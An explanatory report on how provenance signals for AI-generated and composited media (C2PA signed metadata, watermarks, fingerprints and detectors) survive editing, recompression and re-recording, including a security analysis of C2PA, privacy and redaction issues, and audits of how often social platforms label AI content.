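# Provenance signals in composited and remixed media: what survives editing, mixing and re-recording

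## What are provenance signals, and what happens to media after it is made?

A provenance signal is any machine-readable evidence of where an image, audio recording or video came from, or how it was made. Long before generative AI, cameras wrote the date and time into photo files and press agencies added credits, but anyone can change this information. Evidence that is harder to alter became more necessary in the 2020s, when software began to produce faces, voices and street scenes that people cannot reliably tell from recordings. Newsrooms, platforms and legislators now want evidence that does not depend on how media looks or sounds.

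*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the main industry standard, uses "provenance" to mean a file's history and distinguishes it from authenticity, which is whether the content truthfully represents real events. A file with a clean history can still mislead. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) gives the example of an unaltered screenshot with a false caption.

Most provenance tools were designed for a single finished output, such as one camera file or one image from one generator. Much of what people see online is no longer in that state. A work's content lifecycle includes capture or generation, editing, upload, reposting, re-recording and, sometimes, checking. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a review from Tencent's WeChat AI group, opens with a video that reaches a newsroom after several accounts and platforms have handled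 it. A camera may have captured part of the scene, a model may have generated another part, and somebody may have replaced the soundtrack, but the file has no reliable record of any of this.

In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft (January 2026) expect blends of authentic and synthetic content to become the norm. They forecast that these blends will change over the content's lifecycle and that synthetic material will eventually outweigh authentic material. They also expect generators to interleave real and artificial clips in the same video. These forecasts are a study committee's judgement and aren't based on measurement, but some photo apps already apply AI touch-ups without the user realising it.

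### Four sources of evidence

Signed metadata is usually stored in the same file as the content but separately from the pixels or sound. The leading version is the open standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which users see as Content Credentials. A camera, editing program or AI service writes a manifest, a record of the file's origin, edits and sources. It adds a cryptographic hash, a short code that a fixed procedure computes from the exact contents, and signs the whole with a secret key. Because even the smallest change to the contents gives a different hash, the hash ties the manifest to one exact file, which C2PA calls a hard binding. Anyone can check the signature and recompute the hash to learn who signed the record and whether the record or the contents have changed since. These checks don't show whether the signer told the truth, so, as Young and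 colleagues note, trust in the content depends on how much one trusts the signer.

Unlike a visible logo, a watermark in the technical sense is an imperceptible signal embedded in the content. An encoder makes tiny changes to the pixels or sound, and a decoder later reads them without needing the original. Many watermarks carry a payload, a short string of bits that may serve as an identifier. *What Breaks Local Watermarks?* (Yao, Poór and colleagues, 2026) compares five image watermarking tools with payloads of 32 to 256 bits, too short to hold an edit history. A global watermark spreads over the whole work, while a local one occupies a chosen region that software can later locate. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's system had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

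A watermark can show that a work, or something in it, passed through a system that applies that mark. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a trusted service that turns human-written code into a video and marks the result. The mark shows that the service took part, but not who wrote the code. A missing mark does not show that a work was made without AI, because the generator may never have applied one.

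A fingerprint is a compact code that software computes from a work's appearance or sound and compares with codes in a database. Unlike a cryptographic hash, the code is the same, or nearly so, for two works that look or sound alike. Music-recognition apps work this way, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* points out. The comparison shows a checker whether somebody has already registered the work or a near copy of it. Nobody can strip the fingerprint out of a file, because it is stored only in the database. Matches are approximate, however, and Gowal and colleagues note that false matches increase as the database grows.

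An AI detector is a classifier trained on authentic and AI-made examples. It estimates which group a work resembles from traces in the work itself, without using stored or embedded information. This needs no cooperation from whoever made the work, so detectors are often the only option for media from generators that add no mark. However, the estimate holds only for conditions like those in the training and calibration data. Early detectors relied on side effects of image synthesis, such as characteristic frequency patterns, and according to Jia and colleagues they could recognise one production pipeline more reliably than synthetic origin in general.

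Engineers also combine these methods. In the design the Content Authenticity Initiative describes, a watermark holds an identifier for a copy of the manifest on a server, so a checker can recover the manifest after the file has lost it. A watermark or fingerprint used this way is called a soft binding.

### A photograph with a boat in it

Suppose someone generates an image of a rescue boat with AI and pastes it into a news photograph of a flooded street, where it fills 15% of the frame. An editor adds a caption across the bottom, crops one side, and uploads the picture to a social platform, which compresses and resizes it. A user then records their phone screen while scrolling past the picture and reposts the recording on another platform.

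The boat's size is realistic. Yao and colleagues run some of their tests on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, where the object-shaped regions they watermark cover 15.22% of the picture on average.

At first, there may be plenty of evidence. The camera may have signed a manifest for the street, the generator may have put its watermark into the boat, and a press agency may hold a fingerprint of the untouched photograph. Each could be accurate, but each concerns a different thing. A checker who finds the generator's watermark and labels the picture "AI-generated" would be wrong about 85% of it, and one who matches the agency's fingerprint and labels it "authentic" would overlook the generated boat.

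### What editing and circulation do to a signal

Yao and colleagues sort 55 image transformations by whether they alter pixel values, move content to new coordinates, or replace parts of the image. These three categories, plus generative editing and re-recording, cover most changes to media in circulation.

Signal distortion, such as compression, blur, noise or colour filtering, changes the values of pixels or sound samples but not their positions. A hard binding fails immediately because any change to the hashed data changes the hash, so a manifest can remain intact in a recompressed file but no longer match it. A watermark weakens gradually, because the decoder still reads the right places but finds a fainter signal there. Fingerprints hold up fairly well because software typically computes them from a reduced version of the work that already lacks fine detail. Detectors are more vulnerable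 because many rely on fine traces that compression can smooth away.

Cropping, resizing, rotating or flipping an image can misalign its watermark with the decoder, which then recovers noise even though the watermark may be almost undamaged in the pixels. Some systems add a second hidden signal that lets software estimate the rotation or scaling and reverse it before decoding, a process called synchronisation. This cannot restore anything that was cropped out. Cropping also changes the overall composition, which a fingerprint of the whole picture depends on. Young and colleagues point out that such fingerprints cannot match a component shared by two files unless the files as a whole are very similar.

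Pixel replacement includes splicing and adding captions, stickers or blacked-out areas. It destroys any signal in the replaced pixels but leaves signals elsewhere unchanged, so a watermark that repeats its payload across the frame has a fair chance of surviving. Replacement can also add signals from another source. For example, an AI-generated boat pasted into a photograph may carry its generator's watermark into an image otherwise made without AI.

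In a generative edit, a model fills a selected area from its surroundings (inpainting) or extends the picture past its edges (outpainting), but it can also change the rest of the picture. Some of these models encode the whole picture into an internal representation and decode a new picture from it, so even pixels far from the selected area shift by amounts nobody would notice. Yao and colleagues isolated this effect. Inpainting an unrelated area destroyed the watermarks even where the edit barely overlapped them. When they copied the original pixels back everywhere outside the edit, evidence of the watermarks returned to a convincing level for three of their five tools.

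Recapture means recording a work again from a screen or loudspeaker, whether by screenshot, screen recording, camera or microphone. This creates a new file without anything that was attached to the old one, so signed metadata is lost unless a soft binding leads back to it. Only signals in the displayed image or the played sound can survive. A screenshot may copy the pixels almost exactly, while a phone pointed at a monitor adds blur, glare and a skewed angle, causing both distortion and misalignment. Recapture also complicates detection because the new file really does come from a camera or screen recorder, which adds its own traces to the generator's.

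The flood photograph goes through four of the five kinds of change. Adding the boat and the caption replaces pixels, cropping misaligns them, uploading distorts and resizes the image, and screen recording recaptures it. If the editor had also erased a lamp-post with an AI tool, the photograph would have gone through all five.

A sequence like this is more likely to destroy a signal than any single step. Jia and colleagues define a signal's durability as the probability that a checker can still recover it after a transformation the media actually undergoes, given that it was recoverable before. Suppose a signal has a 90% chance of surviving each of the photograph's six steps (paste, caption, crop, upload, screen recording, repost). If the steps worked independently, it would survive all six only 53% of the time. In practice they are not independent, because a mark already weakened by compression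 needs less further damage to become unreadable. Testing one change at a time on a fresh copy therefore gives little information about whether a signal will survive the whole sequence.

All of this is ordinary handling, and none of it requires an intent to destroy evidence. Jia and colleagues distinguish routine processing from adaptive attacks, although the same crop or recompression can be either, depending on why someone chose it and what they knew about the checking system. Someone trying to remove a signal will pick the change that damages it most, so survival rates under ordinary edits are an upper limit on what to expect against an attacker.

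### Detection, attribution, localisation and two kinds of error

*Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (2026) arranges what can be learned from a signal as a ladder. Detection establishes whether a machine made the work, attribution identifies the user who made it, extraction recovers the payload, and localisation finds the region that carries the mark. People also use these terms for evidence other than watermarks, and attribution often means naming the generator, not the user. For the flood photograph, detection shows that AI was involved, attribution identifies the tool that drew the boat, and localisation finds the boat's outline. Detection alone is nearly useless here, because a fully invented flood would give the same result.

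Researchers commonly score localisation by intersection over union, which is the area that the software's map and the true region share, divided by the area the two cover together. If the boat fills 15% of the frame and the software marks 20%, including the whole boat, the score is 15/20, or 0.75.

The true-positive rate is the share of marked (or synthetic) works that a test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of unmarked (or authentic) works that it flags. Gowal and colleagues fix the false-positive rate at a low level, 0.1% in their main comparison, and report how many marked images the test catches. A low rate matters because most of the media a platform checks may be unmarked or authentic. Jia and colleagues give the example of a test that flags 90% of synthetic items and 1% of authentic ones, on a platform where 1% of items are synthetic. Out of 10,000 uploads, the test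 flags 90 of the 100 synthetic items and 99 of the 9,900 authentic ones, so only about 48% of its flags are correct.

In mixed media, it is unclear what counts as a correct alarm. Jia and colleagues propose calling a work synthetic only relative to a question, when a generative step materially changed the property the question is about. By that standard, the flood photograph is synthetic as evidence that rescuers came and authentic as evidence that the street flooded. A benchmark that gives it a single label will count some sensible answers as errors.

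### Counting the bits

For watermarks with a payload, the usual measure of survival is bit accuracy, the share of payload bits the decoder gets right. Random guessing gives about 50%, since each bit is 0 or 1. Bit accuracy can overstate or understate survival.

An identifier is useful only if a checker can reconstruct all of it, so Gowal and colleagues also report code accuracy, which is how often the entire payload is correct. Code accuracy can be much lower than bit accuracy. If errors were independent, a 32-bit payload with 97% bit accuracy would be entirely correct only 38% of the time, unless its designers had used some of the bits for error correction.

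The other problem is that a given bit accuracy is much stronger evidence when the payload is long, for the same reason that 75% heads in a thousand coin tosses is more suspicious than 75% heads in eight. Yao and colleagues therefore also report an evidence score. For *k* correct bits in a payload of *n* bits, they compute the probability that pure guessing would do at least as well:

P[Binomial(*n*, 0.5) ≥ *k*] = Σ C(*n*, *j*) / 2ⁿ, summed over *j* from *k* to *n*

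Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* bits are right. The evidence score is minus the base-10 logarithm of this probability, so a score of 3 means guessing would do as well once in 1,000 tries.

For a 32-bit payload with 25 correct bits, the probability is about 0.00105, just too high for a score of 3. With 26 correct bits it drops to 0.00027, which is low enough. A decoder that gets 75% of the bits right scores about 2.5 on a 32-bit payload (24 correct bits) and 15.6 on a 256-bit payload. The table applies the formula to the payload lengths of the five tools in the comparison.

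| Payload length | Correct bits at 75% accuracy | Evidence score at 75% | Correct bits needed for a score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 24 | 2.5 | 26 (81%) |
| 64 bits | 48 | 4.4 | 45 (70%) |
| 100 bits | 75 | 6.6 | 66 (66%) |
| 256 bits | 192 | 15.6 | 154 (60%) |

The false-positive rate of a fixed cut-off on bit accuracy therefore depends on the length of the mark. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) counts a 256-bit watermark as present when at least 75% of its bits match, because this is the midpoint between chance and perfect recovery. At that length the rule is very strict, and it rejects marks with 60% to 75% of their bits matching, a level that chance would hardly ever produce. With a 32-bit payload, the same rule would wrongly count about one unmarked picture in 286 as watermarked.

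An average evidence score above 3 does not mean that a typical picture passes. On undamaged pictures, the 32-bit tool in Yao and colleagues' comparison averaged 70% bit accuracy and an evidence score of 3.4. A single picture with 70% of its 32 bits right would score at most 2, so the average can only be that high if some pictures decode almost perfectly while others do little better than chance.

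The formula assumes that the checker knows which payload to expect. Attribution usually means comparing the decoded bits with a whole register of users, which makes a chance match more likely. *CLaW* (2026), which describes a watermark for tracing generated images to registered users, applies the same binomial test to the best match in the register. An unrelated picture matches one particular identifier on at least 26 of 32 bits about once in 3,700 tries. With 1,000 registered users and random identifiers, the chance that it matches at least one of them is nearly one in four. Naming a user therefore requires a higher threshold or a longer payload than confirming one expected mark.

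The formula also assumes that a decoder given an unmarked picture produces bits like fair coin tosses. Gowal and colleagues reject this assumption, citing earlier work which found that decoded bits usually do not behave that way. Instead of using a formula for the false-positive rate, they set their threshold with a held-out collection of marked and unmarked pictures, and they let the system abstain when the evidence is unclear. The evidence score is still a fair way to compare tools with payloads of different lengths, but its accuracy as an estimate of how often a deployed system would wrongly flag an unmarked picture depends on the coin-toss assumption.

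## How does signed metadata record a work made from several sources?

A signed manifest matches one exact file, but a composite takes its material from several. C2PA therefore gives each source its own manifest and links them from the manifest of the finished work. In principle, the flood photograph's file could hold the camera's record of the street, the generator's record of the boat, and the editing program's record of how the two were combined.

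### From the contents to the signature

In version 2.3 of the C2PA specification (C2PA, 2026), a manifest consists of assertions, a claim and a signature. An assertion is a labelled statement about the work, such as the camera model, an edit, a thumbnail or a hash of the contents. The claim lists the assertions with a hash of each, and the signature covers the claim. The device or program that creates the manifest usually embeds it in the file but can store it separately.

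A C2PA claim lists the assertions that the signer makes separately from those gathered elsewhere, such as text that a person typed in. A valid signature shows that a gathered assertion has not changed since signing, but C2PA does not attribute its content to the signer.

Every standard manifest must contain exactly one hard binding. The manifest normally sits inside the file it describes, so a hash of the whole file would have to include itself. Signing programs avoid this by leaving the manifest's bytes out of the hash. C2PA calls the omitted part an exclusion range, and it also allows programs to exclude ordinary metadata, such as a photo's location field.

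If someone changes one byte of the street photograph's image data, a validator, the program that checks manifests, finds that the data no longer matches the hash in the binding assertion. Replacing that hash changes the assertion, which then no longer matches its own hash in the claim. Correcting the claim makes the signature invalid, and making a new signature takes the signer's secret key.

Legitimate edits also break the binding, so an editing program that supports C2PA writes a new manifest for the edited file, with a new hash, and signs it with its own key. It keeps the older manifests beside the new one, called the active manifest, in a manifest store. If somebody adds or removes information without changing the content, the program can instead write an update manifest, which has no hard binding of its own and relies on the binding in an earlier manifest.

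To bind metadata to a long video, the signing program can hash the video block by block and combine the hashes into a tree, so that a player can check each block as it arrives. Excerpts still can't be verified, because C2PA requires validators to treat missing content as a failure. A ten-second clip from an hour of signed footage fails even if every block in the clip is intact.

An intact signature also does not prove whose key made it. C2PA keeps a list of certificate issuers it trusts, but companies can sign with certificates from other issuers. *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026) describes the case of BytePlus, which offers the video generator Seedance. BytePlus's manifests pass the cryptographic checks, but its certificates trace back to an issuer that is not on C2PA's list, so a validator that relies on the list reports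 the signer as untrusted.

### Ingredients, source types and regions

Each source that goes into a new work gets an ingredient assertion. This points to the source's manifest, if it has one, and gives the source's relation to the new work:

- **parentOf** marks a work that somebody opened and changed. As the Content Authenticity Initiative explains in its developer documentation, a manifest can have at most one parent, and its first action must be an "opened" action.
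- **componentOf** marks material that somebody put into the work, and it needs a matching "placed" action.
- **inputTo** marks something that a person or program fed into a computation, such as a prompt or a reference image for an AI model. It needs no action of its own.

In an example from C2PA's guidance for implementers, a newspaper's media desk opens a photojournalist's signed picture, crops it and darkens the corners. The new manifest lists the original as its parent and records one action for each change. A work that starts from a blank page or timeline begins with a "created" action instead, and a film assembled this way would have components but no parent.

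Actions can also carry a source type, a label from a vocabulary that the International Press Telecommunications Council maintains. C2PA's white paper *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (30 July 2026), which follows version 2.4 of the specification, gives three labels for generative AI.

| Source type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | A model made the whole work, without existing media as a main input |
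| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | A generative model augmented, corrected or enhanced the work |
| compositeSynthetic | The work mixes several elements, at least one of them from generative AI |

The composite labels overlap. C2PA's example for compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia is a human's photograph combined with AI-generated imagery, which also fits the definition of compositeSynthetic, so the flood photograph could reasonably get either label. In the white paper's sample record for placing an AI-made picture in another work, the "placed" action has the label trainedAlgorithmicMedia because the label describes the inserted picture, not the finished work. A platform that showed this label without its action would present the whole flood photograph as AI-generated.

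An action can also list the regions it affected. In a picture, a region is a rectangle, circle or polygon, measured in pixels or as percentages of the frame. In audio and video, it can be a time span, an area of the frame, a single track or a combination of these. C2PA's examples include a speaker's face that AI replaced between 32.5 and 47 seconds, within a given rectangle, and a sung phrase that AI replaced between 68 and 72 seconds. If somebody swaps a film's soundtrack, the region can be the audio track alone.

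### The flood photograph's record

Suppose that every program involved supports C2PA. One person pastes the boat into the photograph and exports the result, and an editor later opens that file to add the caption and crop the left side. The finished file then holds four manifests, which look roughly like this:

```
1  CAMERA
   created    source type: captured by a device
   binding    hash of the street photograph

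2  IMAGE GENERATOR
   created    source type: trainedAlgorithmicMedia
   binding    hash of the boat image

3  EDITING PROGRAM, first session
   opened     street photograph (parentOf, see manifest 1)
   placed     boat (componentOf, see manifest 2)
              source type: trainedAlgorithmicMedia
              region: starts 40% from left, 40% from top;
                      30% wide, 50% high
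   binding    hash of the combined picture

4  EDITING PROGRAM, second session (active manifest)
   opened     combined picture (parentOf, see manifest 3)
   edited     caption added; source type: humanEdits
   cropped    left fifth of the frame removed
   binding    hash of the finished picture
```

This is much more informative than a single label. A reader can see that the street came from a camera, that the boat came from a model, and roughly where the boat is. If the generator also listed its prompt as an `inputTo` ingredient, the reader could see the prompt too.

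A validator can confirm much less than the record contains. It can check all four signatures, but it can compare only the last hash with the file, because the file no longer contains the original street photograph and boat image. According to C2PA's specification, validators cannot check the hard bindings of ingredients. The link between the camera's manifest and the street in the finished picture therefore depends on the editing program, which should have validated the photograph when somebody opened it. Content Authenticity Initiative software does this when it adds an ingredient. Manifests can also contain thumbnails of the ingredients for a rough comparison by eye.

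The coordinates of the boat's region also have to be adjusted after the crop. C2PA recommends percentages because they stay correct when somebody resizes a picture, but cropping makes them wrong. Once the editor has removed the left fifth, the boat begins 25% from the left edge and is 37.5% wide. A program that drew the coordinates from manifest 3 on the finished picture without adjusting them would cover only part of the boat and some of the street beside it, with an intersection over union of 0.5. The region also records the area somebody meant to change, and a generative edit can alter pixels well beyond that area, as the earlier inpainting tests showed.

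### Where the record thins out

If the boat came from a generator that adds no manifest, the editing program can still list it as an ingredient. A validator will then mark the boat's provenance as unknown, which does not count as an error. If the program has information that AI made the boat, for example because it called the generator itself, it can label the ingredient with a source type. This label is only the signer's declaration, and no record from the generator supports it. C2PA therefore reserves the label for ingredients that have no manifest, and a validator rejects an ingredient that has both.

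The white paper also allows a program to shorten one branch of the record by replacing it with a source type as a summary label, so an ingredient without a manifest may once have had one.

If the person who pasted the boat took it from a website without knowing that AI had made it, the record would show a camera photograph with an unexplained component and no sign of AI, and it would pass validation. If the boat still carried its generator's watermark, the watermark would contradict the manifest.

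The white paper recommends recording regions, but a program that cannot determine them may omit them without affecting validity. Without the region in manifest 3, a reader would know only that the picture contains an AI-made component. Version 2.3 does not define how software should use a region that combines several kinds of range, such as a time span and part of the frame. The list of actions may also be incomplete. C2PA recommends that programs declare whether they have listed every action, and it has a code for cases where they cannot know, such as when the editing program does not understand the effect of another company's filter.

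Signed metadata sometimes doesn't show that an image is a composite. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025), photographers could combine several raw images in the camera, including one from a Z6 III without C2PA, and the camera would sign the result as if it were an approved photo. This didn't require breaking the cryptography, because the camera signed whatever its software passed to the signing step, just as any signing camera will sign a photograph of a screen.

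A program that does not support C2PA usually ends the chain of signed records. *Visual Attribution Limits* tested FFmpeg, a widely used open-source video tool, on clips from four companies that sign their output. Every conversion removed the manifests, even remuxing, which only repackages the encoded video in a new container. FFmpeg also dropped separate tags that follow a Chinese labelling standard, unless told to copy them. Many platforms also end the chain by discarding metadata at upload.

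Once the manifest is gone, a validator cannot distinguish the file from one that never had a manifest. C2PA acknowledges in its security documentation that the standard does not protect against complete removal. If someone later opens the stripped picture in a program that supports C2PA, a new chain begins with the flood photograph as a parent of unknown provenance.

### The 2026 security analysis

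All of these gaps can arise even when everyone follows the rules. Enis Golaszewski, Neal Krawetz and colleagues studied deliberate deception in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, published in April 2026. They used formal methods to analyse version 2.2 of the specification, modelling the protocol mathematically and searching for ways to defeat it. They also examined several validators and C2PA's programme for certifying products. A summary for policymakers extends their conclusions to version 2.4.

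Researchers who analyzed C2PA found that it achieves none of five security goals. They say C2PA promises two of these, that validators can detect tampering with the manifest and that they can detect changes to the parts of a file outside the exclusion ranges. The researchers consider three more goals essential. The signer and the validator should agree on the time of signing, different validators should reach the same verdict, and validators should detect a change to any part of the file.

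The finding about compromised keys is the most damaging because it undermines all five goals. When somebody steals or misuses a signing key, the issuer can revoke the certificate, but C2PA does not require validators to check for revocation. Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III sign an AI-made image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. More than six months later, Adobe's inspection tool still reported the signature as valid and Verifieddit, another certified validator, reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation.

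Composites are more exposed to stolen keys, because each signed ingredient depends on another key. Someone could fake the street photograph and sign it with a stolen camera key, and an honest editor could then import it, see that it validates and sign the finished picture. The editor's signature would be genuine, and the fake photograph would appear to have a sound history.

Golaszewski and colleagues also replaced trusted timestamps without detection. A timestamp authority, an outside service, certifies that a signature existed at a given moment, but the signed data doesn't refer to that timestamp, so anyone can replace it. An honest authority certifies only the current time, so a replacement would normally make a work look newer than it is. Someone could use this to present footage of an old flood as this week's. If the camera recorded a time, that entry is inside the signed claim, so a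 careful checker might notice the conflict. However, some certified validators accepted conflicting timestamps as valid.

Exclusion ranges allowed a different forgery. Because Google's Pixel 10 Pro left location data out of the hash, the researchers could give a photo a false location, which a certified validator displayed without warning. Under C2PA's rules, the signer is not responsible for ordinary metadata, even when the hash covers it. To vouch for a location, the signer has to put it in a signed assertion. Version 2.3 advises programs to include ordinary metadata in the hash where possible and requires validators to issue an informational code when there are extra exclusions, but viewers see that code only if their software shows it.

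Manifests can also stop validating over time. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. C2PA designed trusted timestamps to keep manifests valid after the signer's certificate expires, but it only encourages signers to use them. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a signature without a timestamp could fail before that period ends.

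Certification gives little assurance against these problems, because C2PA relies mainly on companies' reports about their own products and does not inspect functionality or source code.

The researchers' worked examples concern keys, dates, locations and expiry. None involves someone altering a picture's pixels while keeping an honest signer's valid signature. That is a strength of the design, and the researchers describe the underlying cryptography as sound. However, they advise against relying on C2PA yet for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence.

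C2PA does not appear to have published a reply. Some of the suggestions went into version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro, but Golaszewski and colleagues say version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns.

### Privacy and redaction

Two of these weaknesses come from decisions C2PA made to protect privacy. Exclusion ranges let people remove a location after signing. Revocation checks are optional because asking an issuer about a certificate can reveal that somebody is examining a file signed with it. Golaszewski and colleagues think C2PA could protect privacy without these weaknesses. Extra signatures could cover data that people may want to remove, and validators could consult published lists of revoked certificates, a method that C2PA currently forbids.

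WITNESS, a human rights group that generally supports transparency rules for AI, has a broader objection. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, quotes its scenario of a documentary filmmaker whose editing software supports C2PA. By default, the software uses an identity extension to attach her account details to every export, and she has never opened the advanced menu where this can be turned off. She films managers confronting workers who are organising without official recognition, and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation. The file contains her name, although she has used no AI.

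Ingredients can carry the same personal information into other people's work. C2PA recommends that editing programs copy an ingredient's manifests into the new work's manifest store. If a broadcaster used the filmmaker's clip in a news report, the broadcast file could contain her manifest, with her name, her device and perhaps where she was filming. A thumbnail of the original clip might also show a face that the broadcaster had blurred. C2PA warns in its white paper that prompts listed as ingredients can contain personal information too.

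Removing a person's name may not keep them anonymous. WITNESS argues that an investigator could combine times, places and device identifiers from many published works into a profile of one person, even if no single file identifies them. It also fears that governments will require journalists to register their identity before their work can carry credentials, which they could do without any change to the standard.

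C2PA's remedy is redaction. An editing program may delete an assertion from an ingredient's manifest or overwrite it with zeros, but the new claim must list each redacted assertion. The list gives each assertion's type, so a reader can tell that metadata or a thumbnail is missing but not what it contained. The ingredient's signature remains valid because it covers the hashes in the claim, not the assertions themselves. If a program redacts the assertion that refers to an ingredient, it must also delete that ingredient's manifest unless something else refers to it. The filmmaker could use an update manifest to redact her own file before sending it, if she knew there was something to remove.

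C2PA forbids programs to redact the hard binding or the list of actions, because readers need these to check the file and understand its history. The actions can include the time of each step and the software used, which could help somebody build a profile of the person who made the edits. Validation fails if a program redacts a manifest that an older form of the ingredient assertion refers to.

A program can also remove the source's entire manifest. The broadcaster's report would then list a clip of unknown provenance, and viewers would have to rely on the broadcaster's word for where it came from. Neither method affects copies of the original file already in circulation. If a server still holds the original manifest, a checker could also use a soft binding to recover the details that she or the broadcaster had removed.

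## Do the marks survive upload, and do platforms show them?

Few people use a validator. They see a picture in a feed, and they learn where it came from only if the generator marked it and the platform read the mark and displayed the result. Since 2025, reporters have tested each of these steps, mostly with files straight from an AI tool.

### Which generators mark their output

By December 2026 most large providers marked at least some of their output, usually with both metadata and a watermark. Some moved faster because of a European deadline, which gave generators on the market before August 2026 until 2 December to add machine-readable marks (Cornelißen, 2026, *Mistral kennzeichnet jetzt seine KI-Ausgaben*).

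OpenAI has put Content Credentials on images since 2024. In May 2026, it added Google's SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own products (announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). OpenAI's audio has had SynthID since July, but OpenAI's help page lists no signed metadata for it.

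Google's use of SynthID has grown quickly. In *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (May 2026), Google reports marking over 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio. It also adds C2PA metadata in a growing number of its tools, including the image model Nano Banana Pro, according to *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*.

| Provider | Metadata | Watermark | Where the marks apply |
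|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C2PA on images | SynthID on images and audio | Supported output of ChatGPT, Codex and the API |
| Google | C2PA in a growing number of tools | SynthID on images, video and audio | Google's generative media products |
| Meta | Unsigned "made by AI" tag (as of March 2026) | Content Seal on images | Every picture from its generator Muse Image has the watermark |
| ByteDance | C2PA | Its own invisible watermark | TikTok, CapCut and other ByteDance apps |
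| Mistral | C2PA on supported files | In text and generated speech | Always on in the Vibe app; off by default in the API and in Studio |

Whether generated media is marked can depend on a provider's default settings. The French company Mistral announced its marks on 2 December 2026 in *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*. Media from its Vibe app always carries them, but developers who call the API have to request them each time, because some customers may prefer to add their own. A company that does neither will publish unmarked media made with the same models. Customers who run Mistral's software on their own machines also have to supply their own signing certificate. According to Cornelißen, an outside provider generates and marks Mistral's pictures.

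OpenAI's video app Sora, which launched in autumn 2025 and shut down about six months later, had a similar gap. *The Washington Post* reported in *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) that the developer version added neither the visible logo nor the signed metadata that app users got.

### What an upload does to a file

Some marks are lost before upload. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a quick test in which a video saved with Sora's download button kept its Content Credentials, while the same video saved by right-clicking and choosing "Save as" did not. But a user on the forum LessWrong reported in *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly* that the metadata was present only in downloads that lacked the visible logo. These were small tests, possibly of different versions of the app. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that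 coverage can vary with how a user exports a file.

Platforms rarely serve an upload in its original form. Their servers decode a picture into plain pixels, scale it to the sizes that phones and browsers need, and compress each size into a new file. Video goes through the same process at several resolutions. The encoder receives only pixels and sound, so the new file lacks the original's manifest unless the platform's engineers deliberately carry it over. Platforms also have a privacy reason to drop metadata, since a phone photo's metadata may reveal where its owner lives.

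Recompression breaks the hard binding, so copying the old manifest into the new file is not enough. To preserve the provenance chain, a platform has to sign a new manifest for every version it serves, as an editing program does.

A cheaper option is for the platform to read the metadata when the file arrives, record the result in its own database and show a label beside the post. The label can be accurate, but it is attached to the post, so if a user downloads the picture and uploads it elsewhere, the next platform receives a file with no metadata. Some platforms don't show a label at all. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, that many platforms read C2PA data and sometimes use it only internally.

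### How often platforms add a label

In October 2025, *The Washington Post* made a video with Sora, confirmed that the file's Content Credentials named OpenAI as the issuer, and posted the video to eight large social platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials, including platforms owned by members of C2PA's steering committee. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, and it put the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that they had to click to see. A test of one clip can't show how often platforms label such videos.

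For its first audit, a larger one the same month, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, with 55%. Among AI videos, TikTok labelled only those made with its own generator. Google and Meta regularly failed to label the output of their own tools, even on their own platforms.

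Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports higher shares on every platform except Instagram. In *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which maintains the source-type vocabulary that C2PA uses, worked out from these results which metadata each platform seemed to read.

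| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Metadata it appeared to read |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA, but not the unsigned IPTC tag |
| Pinterest | 67% | The IPTC tag, and C2PA as OpenAI wrote it |
| YouTube | About 50% | C2PA from OpenAI, but not the IPTC tag |
| TikTok | About one third | Not the IPTC tag |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | The IPTC tag, but not C2PA |

LinkedIn and Pinterest had the two best scores. LinkedIn recognised everything from OpenAI and Google but nothing from Meta, whose generator wrote only the unsigned tag. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's and Meta's files but missed Google's, because it could not interpret the more complex C2PA entries that Google used. If the test files came evenly from the three companies, recognising two of the three would give each platform 67%. The failures on these platforms look like format mismatches, which engineers could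 fix without better watermarking. IPTC recommends that generators write both kinds of metadata.

File format doesn't fully explain the results, because Indicator found that they also depended on the upload device. This suggests that some files lost their metadata on the way to the platform.

Advertising appears to do worse. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, reports a study by Resemble AI, which sells detection software. The company checked Facebook and Instagram ad files from 509 brands and flagged about one in 11 as containing AI media. Detectors can be wrong, but one in 11 implies about 37,000 files in all, so a false-positive rate of 1% would account for some 340 of the 3,379 flags. That would still leave roughly 3,000 files, two of them with disclosures.

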